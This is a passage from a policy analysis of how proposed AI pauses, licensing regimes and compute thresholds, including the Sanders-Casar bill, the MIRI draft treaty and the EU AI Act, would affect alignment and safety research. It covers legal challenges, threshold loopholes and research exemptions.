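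Such doubts matter more because the penalties are severe. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says they apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's pauses and prohibitions, and compares the maximum prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A team that deliberately keeps a run just under the compute threshold is complying with it, but might still worry that doing so could count as an attempt to "circumvent" the bill. Even if the researchers accept the risk, their university or cloud provider may not.

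The amount of research deterred is hard to measure, because a regulator can count the applications it refuses but not the projects that nobody proposed. It depends more on how clear a rule is than on how strict it is. A low threshold that researchers can easily check their training runs against may deter fewer permitted experiments than a lenient but vague rule about "dangerous characteristics".

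### Fewer open-weight models to study

An approval requirement can hinder even researchers who never need a permit, if the companies whose models they use need one. Most of the experiments in the previous section started from a model that a company had published. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, describes approval rules that would cover training a model, publishing its weights, and providing access to it through the developer's servers. An authority has good reason to be strictest about publishing weights, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

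Researchers could keep using existing open-weight models unless the law also restricted running or modifying them. But if American companies stopped publishing new ones, outside groups would either keep working on older models or turn to foreign ones such as Alibaba's Qwen series, whose release an American agency does not control. They could continue research on general methods this way for years, but their checks on the newest American models would suffer almost immediately.

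### The argument that a pause harms alignment

Nora Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that slower development would set safety research back, rather than give researchers extra time that might justify these burdens. She says alignment improves through a feedback loop in which researchers observe how a model behaves, correct it and observe it again. A pause would break this loop because researchers could test ideas only on existing models. In 2023 those were GPT-4 and weaker models, and Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 quite well.

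Belrose also argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, made language models safer but also turned them into useful products. If most good alignment methods also improve capabilities, a government can't freeze capabilities without restricting alignment research. Belrose expects that officials would want to check each safety project for effects on capabilities, and that this would slow safety research as the Food and Drug Administration slows medical research. She gives no figures for the delay.

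As evidence, Belrose cites the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general language model to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, much of which she considers useless or misleading. She fears that a pause would bring back those conditions.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers before 2020 had nothing like today's systems, whereas a pause now would leave them with models far stronger than GPT-4 and many unsolved problems to study. Emergent misalignment and reward hacking, for example, both appear in open-weight models. Much of Belrose's optimism also rests on researchers being able to read and change every weight in a neural network, which they can do with existing models as well as new ones. Her argument therefore applies more strongly to a rule that stops people from modifying existing large models, as the Sanders and Casar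 pause might, than to a rule that only stops companies from training larger ones.

Belrose's other main objection is that chips would keep improving during a pause, so when it ended, developers could suddenly train much stronger models, with little time to correct mistakes. She assumes that computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which makes computing 16 times cheaper after ten years. At that rate, it would become only about 1.7 times cheaper during a two-year pause, so the danger depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. *Pause For Thought*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of the 2023 debate, includes among the arguments against a pause the related worry that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause would hurt them and help their rivals.

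Belrose argues that the burden of proof is on those who want a moratorium, since governments don't pause most new technologies. When Belrose republished the essay as a guest post later in 2023, a reader replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, so the usual presumption doesn't apply to AI.

### The reply that slower progress buys time

Supporters of limits answer that the total amount of safety research matters less than how much of it is finished before dangerous systems arrive. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a treaty that caps the compute anyone may use to train a model and raises the cap when certain conditions are met. One possible condition is progress in what Finke calls preparedness, which includes alignment, interpretability and society's ability to cope with AI. Finke recommends a fixed initial period,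 during which a new organisation works out when development can safely continue.

This design makes lifting the restriction depend on safety research, so a licensing system that slows the research also prolongs the restriction. If officials will raise the cap only once experts agree that alignment methods work, every month researchers spend waiting for permits may delay that agreement.

Finke points out that a compute cap would not stop AI progress, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. That weakens Belrose's case, since safety researchers would still get somewhat stronger models to study. It also weakens the reply to her, because the cap would provide less extra time than its supporters might hope.

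Some proposals would let research on stronger models continue in one place. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP. The laboratory would also study alignment. The proposal from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, would preserve access to current, safe AI applications, but it would restrict "dangerous AI research" as well as large training runs. A safety project that also improved capabilities could therefore be restricted.

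### What each side has to assume

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that without any restriction, developers would build dangerously capable models in three years. A restriction delays this by *D* years. Licensing multiplies the length of each safety project by *s*, and a share *a* of safety progress is possible only with models stronger than the restriction allows. Researchers then complete at least as much work before the dangerous models arrive if:

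**3 + D ≥ 3 × s / (1 − a)**

In the twelve-run example, *s* is about 1.12 with one review of the whole programme and 2.43 with a review of every run. The table shows how many years of delay the restriction must produce for safety research to break even.

| Share of safety progress that needs stronger models | Safety research exempt from review | One 30-day review per project | A 30-day review of every run |
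|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.7 | 11.6 |
| 80% | 12.0 | 13.8 | 33.4 |

Belrose's conclusion follows if a high share of safety research needs stronger models, or if other countries carry on and the real delay is short. Her opponents' conclusion requires a fairly low share, a lasting delay, and light review. If officials had to approve every run, a restriction would have to delay dangerous models by more than four years to break even, even if no safety research needed stronger models.

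The calculation favors a pause by treating every year of research as equally valuable. Work on a model shortly before its release may be worth more than work on a weaker model years earlier. It also assumes that safety researchers would use the extra time, but companies might cut their safety teams if they had no new products to prepare.

On the other hand, it counts only research and leaves out the benefit of postponing a catastrophe. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the Sanders and Casar bill in a personal capacity, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development, according to the Los Angeles Times.

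The experiments in the previous section suggest that a good deal of progress is possible without stronger models, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating what share of safety research needs such models. Researchers could only run experiments on the models they had, so problems that appear only in future systems are missing, and the experiments probably understate that share.

Exempting safety research from review reduces the required delay to the figures in the first column. It doesn't help the share of work that needs stronger models unless it also lets someone build those models or gives researchers access to them.

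### Marcus's objection to a permanent ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a prominent critic of AI companies, but he opposed the Sanders and Casar bill on the day it was announced, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and he wants a federal AI agency. But he rejects a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI, which he thinks would leave the United States behind. He also considers the bill naive about how hard it is to measure whether a system has reached human performance, and he fears that authoritarians could exploit the vagueness.

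The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence after he wrote, which answers part of his complaint about breadth. But the ban is still permanent, and according to the 3 September summary, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Researchers could not keep such a system for study, even in isolation, unless Congress changed the law.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Aguirre's text would let developers keep working on narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more capable and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. This would leave most safety research on small models unrestricted and give companies a reason to fund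 it. It would not settle how researchers could gather convincing evidence about a stronger class of model before anyone may build one. They would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, or the authority would have to allow a limited experiment first.

### Whether the First Amendment protects model training

An American licensing rule could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The outcome is uncertain because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that people write to train a model, but probably not its weights. Engineers read, teach and discuss training code, whereas the weights are billions of numbers that serve as instructions to a machine and that nobody reads as a message.

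Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, from the 1990s. Bernstein had written Snuffle, an encryption program, as an academic project, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. A federal district court agreed that the rules restricted his speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a computer. The case ended before it reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts.

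The distinction between conduct and speech helps the government in the case of safety research, because a permit requirement for training runs restricts what a researcher does with a computer. The researcher can still publish the training code and argue about it. The researcher's best answer is that the experiment exists to produce a published finding, so a rule against running it prevents the finding. That answer is stronger for a university group than for a company training a product, because courts have long protected academic freedom.

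If a court did treat training as protected speech, a licensing rule would be a prior restraint, which restricts speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher explain that a court can still uphold such a rule if it includes four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. A rule that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, without regard to its content, doesn't need these safeguards.

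The Sanders and Casar bill, as reported, would do badly on several of these because the secretary could redefine "advanced" AI at will, the initial pause has no fixed end, and developers would have to satisfy the department before deployment. A moratorium is also riskier in court than a licence. Mark and Scher warn that it could come close to a direct ban on publication, which the government can justify only by proving "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

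Even prompt decisions could add up to a long delay for a project that needs many approvals. A court would normally ask whether the agency decided each application in a reasonable time. Twelve successive 30-day decisions might all pass that test and still add 51 weeks to the project.

The government has a stronger case when its rule doesn't depend on the content of a model's output. Courts have repeatedly upheld limits on what software does, including limits on code that helps people make untraceable guns, even when they left open whether code is speech. A content-neutral rule must be substantially related to an important government interest. If the rule depends on content, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction, which is much harder. National security can be a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court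 let the government forbid even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States.

### How a research exemption changes the legal case

An exemption would usually help the government defend the law in court. To be narrowly tailored, a law must not restrict much more speech than its purpose requires, and a law that stops a university from fine-tuning a harmless 1-billion-parameter model is easy to challenge on that ground. Exempting such work removes the most sympathetic plaintiffs and leaves the government to defend rules on large commercial models.

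An exemption's wording can also make the law easier to challenge. A compute threshold is content-neutral because the calculation is the same whatever the research is about, but an exemption for "safety research" requires someone to decide which subjects qualify. A researcher refused an exemption for work on political bias, for example, could argue that the law favours some topics over others. The argument might fail if the court saw the rule as one about dangerous conduct, but it would give the researcher grounds to ask for the stricter test.

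An exemption can also be too generous. If a law bans a large model as an intolerable danger but lets anyone build an identical one by calling it research, a judge may doubt that the danger is the real reason for the ban. Mark and Scher themselves say that effective approval rules must cover models from universities as well as industry. Congress could address this doubt by attaching security conditions to exempt work on dangerous models, so that the law treats that work differently because it is less risky.

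If officials decide who gets the exemption, they need clear criteria and deadlines too, because discretion over an exemption can restrict speech as much as discretion over a permit. A statute that automatically exempts a defined class of runs avoids this problem.

Congress would take a much larger legal risk if it required permit holders to keep their findings secret. An order forbidding researchers to publish restricts speech directly, whether or not model weights count as speech. Mark and Scher identify one prominent case in which a court blocked publication on secrecy grounds, the 1979 dispute over a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

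## Exemption by amount of compute

The simplest way to exempt small projects is to require approval only for training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. A researcher can calculate the total before the run starts, and an official can check it. Nobody has to decide whether the work is really safety research or whether the laboratory deserves trust. University groups and start-ups whose runs fall below the threshold can begin immediately.

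A compute threshold spares small organisations because large runs are expensive. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million and a run of 10^22 FLOP about $10,000. A university department can often afford a $10,000 experiment but hardly ever a $10 million one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists sparing small organisations among the main advantages of thresholds, because compute is also objective and regulators can verify it after training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, add that companies that rent out computing power could help check how much compute a run used without seeing the developer's proprietary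 information.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, since better data or algorithms can make one model much more capable than another of the same size. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using a threshold to select models for closer evaluation, not as the only basis for deciding which rules apply to them. An approval regime relies more heavily on the threshold, because a project's compute alone determines whether it needs permission.

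### Where the main proposals set the threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. The strictest of the four is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The others are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and the plan for a global "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

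| Proposal | Approval or monitoring starts at | Ban starts at | Separate rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No level given | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability, with no FLOP figure |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | None |

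Koopmanschap and Barten say the pause-button plan bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that figure only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the team probably had a ban in mind. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe the 10^22 level in the draft treaty as monitoring, but Scher and colleagues would in effect require research groups to get approval. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP could start, American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would both have to approve it in writing, and the treaty's technical body would need access to all the training code and data.

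Of the new training runs in the earlier table of projects, only those in the two pretraining studies, by O'Brien and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues, would need approval at a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Each of those runs used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A single AuditBench model organism takes far less compute, and 10^22 FLOP is almost 600 times the amount it needs. At a threshold of 10^23 FLOP or higher, none of the new runs would need approval.

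The higher levels affect research mainly by limiting which base models can be trained. A ban at 10^24 would stop anyone from training another Olmo 3 32B (1.1 × 10^24) or Llama 3.3 70B (6.3 × 10^24), although developers could still train another Gemma 2 9B or Olmo 3 7B with approval. A threshold of 10^25 would cover none of these four models, but it would cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the first section's example and probably Claude Opus 4.8. A threshold of 10^27 is about 28 times the compute of that 400-billion-parameter run and would cover none of the models whose compute is estimated in the earlier sections.

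Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They calculate that a run of that size takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. That is a lot of equipment for an individual but not for a university department.

A tenfold change in a low threshold can decide whether research is covered. The European Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for the European Union (EU) duties on general-purpose models and raised it to 10^23 after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's reference models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The two pretraining studies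 used more compute than the proposed threshold but less than the final one.

Three of the four proposals also limit how fast a cluster of chips may run. Miotti's team would regulate clusters above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100 chips), Aguirre would start at 10^18, and Scher and colleagues would start at 16 H100s. Because these limits apply to equipment, a university with a few hundred chips would be supervised even if its researchers never trained anything above 10^22 FLOP.

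### Fine-tuning a strong model

Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways to build a more capable model without crossing a training threshold. Developers already use all of them for ordinary reasons, so restricting them also affects people who aren't trying to evade the law.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company has trained a model with 8 × 10^25. It then trains the model further on general text with another 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither run reaches the threshold, so a law that applies the threshold to each run separately would not cover the model. The EU's AI Act avoids this by counting cumulative compute, including fine-tuning.

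Pistillo and Villalobos advise against counting all fine-tuning. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, far too many for a regulator to track. They would count further training only once it exceeds 15% of the compute used for the original model, in one run or several combined.

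The 15% comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as training compute rises. Pistillo and Villalobos take a 2% fall in error as the smallest improvement that can't be put down to chance. The compute needed for it is:

**0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original**

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. The rule would barely restrict safety researchers. For Llama 3.3 70B, 15% is about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 55,000 times the compute for one AuditBench model organism.

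However, the rule measures general ability, and someone can teach a model a dangerous skill or remove its safeguards with far less compute. The longest fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood used only about 0.05% of their pretraining compute, and models with earlier kinds of safeguard failed much sooner. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A compute limit low enough to stop such changes would also stop the training of model organisms, which uses similar amounts.

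### Distillation and the reuse of old weights

In distillation, a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives a more extreme example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. DistilBERT is a small, early language model, so this is weak evidence about how well distillation works for frontier models.

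Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to cover distilled models. A law could cover every model distilled from one above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, for example from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. EU guidelines already count the original model's compute when a developer distils it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

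Covering every student model would greatly hinder safety research. Researchers often have a strong model write the training data for an experiment, as Chen and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 5. If this counts as distillation, a harmless model with 1 billion parameters would need the same permission as the commercial model that wrote its training documents. The tenfold reduction would hinder research much less, because a typical fine-tuning run would stay below the threshold even if it fell from 10^22 to 10^21.

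The stricter fix is also less necessary under an approval regime than under a law on released models. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a company could train a large teacher model, never release it, and sell only a student model below the threshold. If training itself requires approval, the company needs permission for the teacher too. The loophole remains for teachers trained before the law took effect or in a country without such a law.

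Developers can reuse old models in other ways. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new one. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the new agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and ended up 42% better. "Reincarnation" uses an earlier reinforcement learning agent to train its successor. This takes 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old agent and 2 to 5 times less to beat it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose the same tenfold reduction for both techniques.

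Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model. This saves 20% to 76% of the compute, so Pistillo and Villalobos would lower a 10^26 threshold to 5 × 10^25 for such models, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. The lower threshold would rarely affect safety researchers, who have little reason to enlarge the models they study.

A more serious problem is that these repairs, though each makes evasion harder, together remove much of the simplicity that made a threshold attractive. Once the threshold depends on the training method, a researcher has to work out which category a run belongs to before knowing which threshold applies. The categories overlap, and Pistillo and Villalobos admit that the compute savings they report come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

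### Splitting a run

A developer could also divide one large run into stages, each below the threshold. The law could address this by adding up the compute used in all the stages, but it would then have to define which runs to count together.

Adding up all the runs in a project could catch work that poses no such problem, such as the first Gemma Scope, whose hundreds of small networks did not make one another more powerful. Adding up everything a company spends on development would catch even more. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that companies spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, including experiments and models they never release. A rule on total spending would therefore count the failed attempts that safety researchers also need to make.

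It would be more precise to add only runs that change the same weights one after another:

**compute of a model = compute of its latest run + compute of the model that run started from**

By this formula, ten successive runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP on one model count as 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds a threshold of 10^22. The formula would not add together the compute for the 56 AuditBench model organisms, because the team made them in parallel from the same model. But the total for each would include the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.3 70B, unless the law restarts the count when another group trains a published model further.

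Scher and colleagues' draft measures each run separately but makes it slow to split a large run into smaller ones. It forbids clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities and forbids owners to move chips between sites to avoid monitoring. A developer using 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

### Spending compute at inference

A developer can train a weaker model and use more compute for inference (running the trained model), for example by having it write a thousand answers to each request and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. The gains usually level off beyond that point, but they continue for longer in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to 1 million times more compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

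Existing laws do not deal with this. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing compute threshold regimes and finds that none places any obligation on inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's total. By their estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP per request. At 10^14 per request, it would count as a model of 10^26. (Their own example goes to 10^15, but that is a ten-thousandfold increase, not the thousandfold one they describe.)

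*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) objects that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Someone would have to monitor that use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track when the inference compute spent on a model passes a set level above its training compute, but acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

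This repair could affect more safety research than the others, because it would apply even to people who don't train models. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, a tester often has to let it try many times or work for a long time. The same downloaded model might therefore be exempt in ordinary use but need approval during a thorough safety test. The benefit is also uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos note that high inference costs make a product expensive to run, which may discourage companies from using this loophole. The cost would matter less to a criminal who needs only a few good answers.

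### Who inherits the compute of a large model

If the law counts all the compute that went into a model, a graduate student who fine-tunes a frontier company's model has to count the company's compute too. The fine-tuning run in the first section's example would cost about $240 at Pistillo and Villalobos's price, but its 400-billion-parameter base model took 150,000 times as much compute. Under a 10^25 threshold, the student would need approval to fine-tune that model on even one token.

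The table shows how much training the student could do on that model before each rule applied.

| Rule | New compute allowed | Training tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above 10^25, all upstream compute counts | None | None | None |
| Approval for each run above 10^22 (Scher and colleagues) | 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 billion | $10,000 |
| Ban on post-training runs above 10^23 (Scher and colleagues) | 10^23 FLOP | 42 billion | $100,000 |
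| 15% of the original compute (Pistillo and Villalobos) | 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.25 trillion | $5.4 million |
| One third of the original compute (EU) | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 trillion | $12 million |

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*, and even then the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes the one-third figure as an "indicative criterion" and notes that it applies only to outside modifiers. If the original developer trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result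 as the same model, so the rule does not help safety teams inside the largest companies.

The one-third rule would exempt almost all outside safety research, but it was written to decide who must provide documentation. If it were used to decide who needs approval, it would be too generous for large models. A developer could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model in the example and stay below a third, even though a new model trained with that much compute would exceed a 10^25 threshold. For very small models, the rule is strict. The first section's model with 1 billion parameters took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, so an experiment that trained it on 7 billion more tokens would exceed the limit without making anything dangerous. The modifier also has to know how much compute the original model took, which companies don't always publish.

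A fixed limit on new post-training compute avoids these problems. Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which is more than 400 times the compute in the student's run. The student wouldn't need approval either, because the run is far below the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using large models whose weights are already public, so they aim only to prevent large modifications. A fixed limit still has to be low enough to do that. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of one of the largest models as a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 300 times the 10^23 limit in the draft treaty.

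The definition of training compute can also cause trouble. A recital in the AI Act counts computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". Researchers who train a model to be deceptive could argue that they are not enhancing it, and an official could disagree. The test would then depend on the researcher's purpose, which a compute threshold was mainly meant to avoid. Erben and colleagues would instead count all computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's weights, with specific exclusions. This is clearer, but the base model's compute would still count toward the student's total unless an exclusion covered it.

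### How algorithmic progress erodes a threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

**years = log 10 / log g**

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. The table also includes faster rates of 3-fold and 6-fold a year. It starts from a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today, and the last column shows when that capability would need no more compute than one of the pretraining studies.

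| Yearly gain | Needs 10^24 FLOP after | Needs 10^23 FLOP after | Needs 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |

These rates describe average progress in training, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower. But even at the slowest of these rates, within three years a threshold of 10^25 would miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

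A cap on training would not necessarily stop algorithmic progress from eroding a compute threshold. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that an agreement would have to lower its threshold over time.

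Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel regularly adjust the threshold when new models reach a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would need further approval to last more than 30 days. An early version of Senate Bill 1047 would have adjusted automatically by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Automatic adjustment saves the regulator work, but researchers would have to predict how well a model will perform before training it.

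If a law is aimed only at the largest developers, a fixed compute threshold will cover too many models as training runs grow. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 of them above 10^26. It finds that the number of covered models would be more stable if the threshold were set relative to the largest existing model. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Such a threshold would rise as companies trained larger models, so it would be unlikely to affect small developers. But it would be a poor fit for a law meant to prevent a particular danger, because the models it exempted would become more capable every year.

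Supporters of an approval regime therefore have good reason to lower the threshold, and each reduction brings it closer to covering safety research. If a regulator started at 10^25 and cut the threshold to a third each year to match a 3-fold yearly gain, it would cover the two pretraining studies after about five and a half years. Scher and colleagues' approval level of 10^22 would cover them from the start. If that level fell at the same rate, it would cover a single AuditBench model organism in less than six years, or in about three and a half if the yearly gain were 6-fold.

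Safety researchers would benefit from better algorithms too. A future team could train a model as capable as O'Brien and colleagues' with less compute. If the compute needed for its experiments fell as fast as the threshold, the team would never need approval. But researchers will probably want to use the saved compute to train stronger models, since some problems appear only in those. A run of 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP might then produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 today, and a regulator would have a legitimate reason to examine it.

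The compute needed for fine-tuning depends mostly on the size of the base model and the amount of new data, and training a model organism doesn't become more dangerous when someone finds a way to pretrain with less compute. A law could therefore let an agency lower the threshold for new models but keep the post-training limit in the statute, where only the legislature could change it.

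## Exemption by research purpose

A compute threshold treats a safety experiment and a commercial run of the same size alike. A purpose exemption would distinguish them based on the developer's reason for training the model. It would matter most for safety projects that could exceed a threshold, such as the two pretraining studies, or a small fine-tuning run on a very large model if the law counts the base model's compute. Two existing laws on AI products and one draft treaty show how legislators might define such an exemption.

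### The European Union's two exclusions

The AI Act excludes research in two places. Article 2(6) (as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) covers AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development on any AI system or model before the developer sells it or puts it into service. *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that this includes work on future products, so the exclusion applies to a company preparing a commercial model as well as to a university.

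A developer can put a system into service by using it internally, so internal use may end the Article 2(8) exclusion. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that Article 2(6) then exempts only the few internal models that a company trained and uses purely for science. It would not cover an unreleased model that a company's engineers use to write product code, though it would probably cover a model that a team deliberately makes deceptive for study and uses only in experiments.

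Article 2(6) is narrow because the word "sole" applies to why a model was developed as well as how it is used. Meta built Llama 3.3 70B as a general-purpose model, and the original does not become a research model when a safety group downloads it. Under the recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research. The group could argue that its fine-tuned copy is a new model developed only for science, but a regulator or court would have to agree.

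Neither exclusion requires an application. The developer decides whether it qualifies and has to defend that decision only if a regulator challenges it. A developer could abuse this freedom because the point at which testing becomes real use is unclear. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which discusses medical AI, describes several hypothetical cases in which a developer deploys a system offshore, feeds live data into a supposedly simulated environment, splits a model across several systems, or quietly collects data at a hospital.

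### China's exclusion for work that the public cannot use

Several Chinese ministries issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The measures regulate services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. AGORA's English version is an unofficial translation, so anyone with a borderline case, such as a trial open to a few hundred invited users, would have to consult the Chinese text.

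The exclusion covers a Chinese developer until it offers the model to the public as a service, even if it uses the model internally. The developer does not have to show a scientific purpose.

Copying China's exclusion or Article 2(8) into an approval regime would defeat the regime. Both exclude work done before a product reaches anyone, which includes every training run. A company could train the largest model in the world without permission and apply only when it wanted to sell access. Article 2(6) would undermine the regime less because it depends on purpose, but an official would have to judge that purpose before the model existed.

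### What the MIRI draft permits for safety

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 restricts some research directly, even when it uses little compute. They concede that this is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that limits on training runs would fail if algorithms kept improving. They cite an estimate that the transformer architecture alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2.

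Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of work: substantially better training methods for general-purpose AI, decentralised training methods that could escape monitoring, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and the design of better AI chips. A new research controls division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and share it with the division. They could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

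No clause exempts alignment or interpretability research by name. Such work is legal unless it would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or undermine verification, because the article restricts only research that does so. Training a sparse autoencoder on an existing model, for example, would normally be legal. The draft expressly permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, but has no equivalent sentence for alignment.

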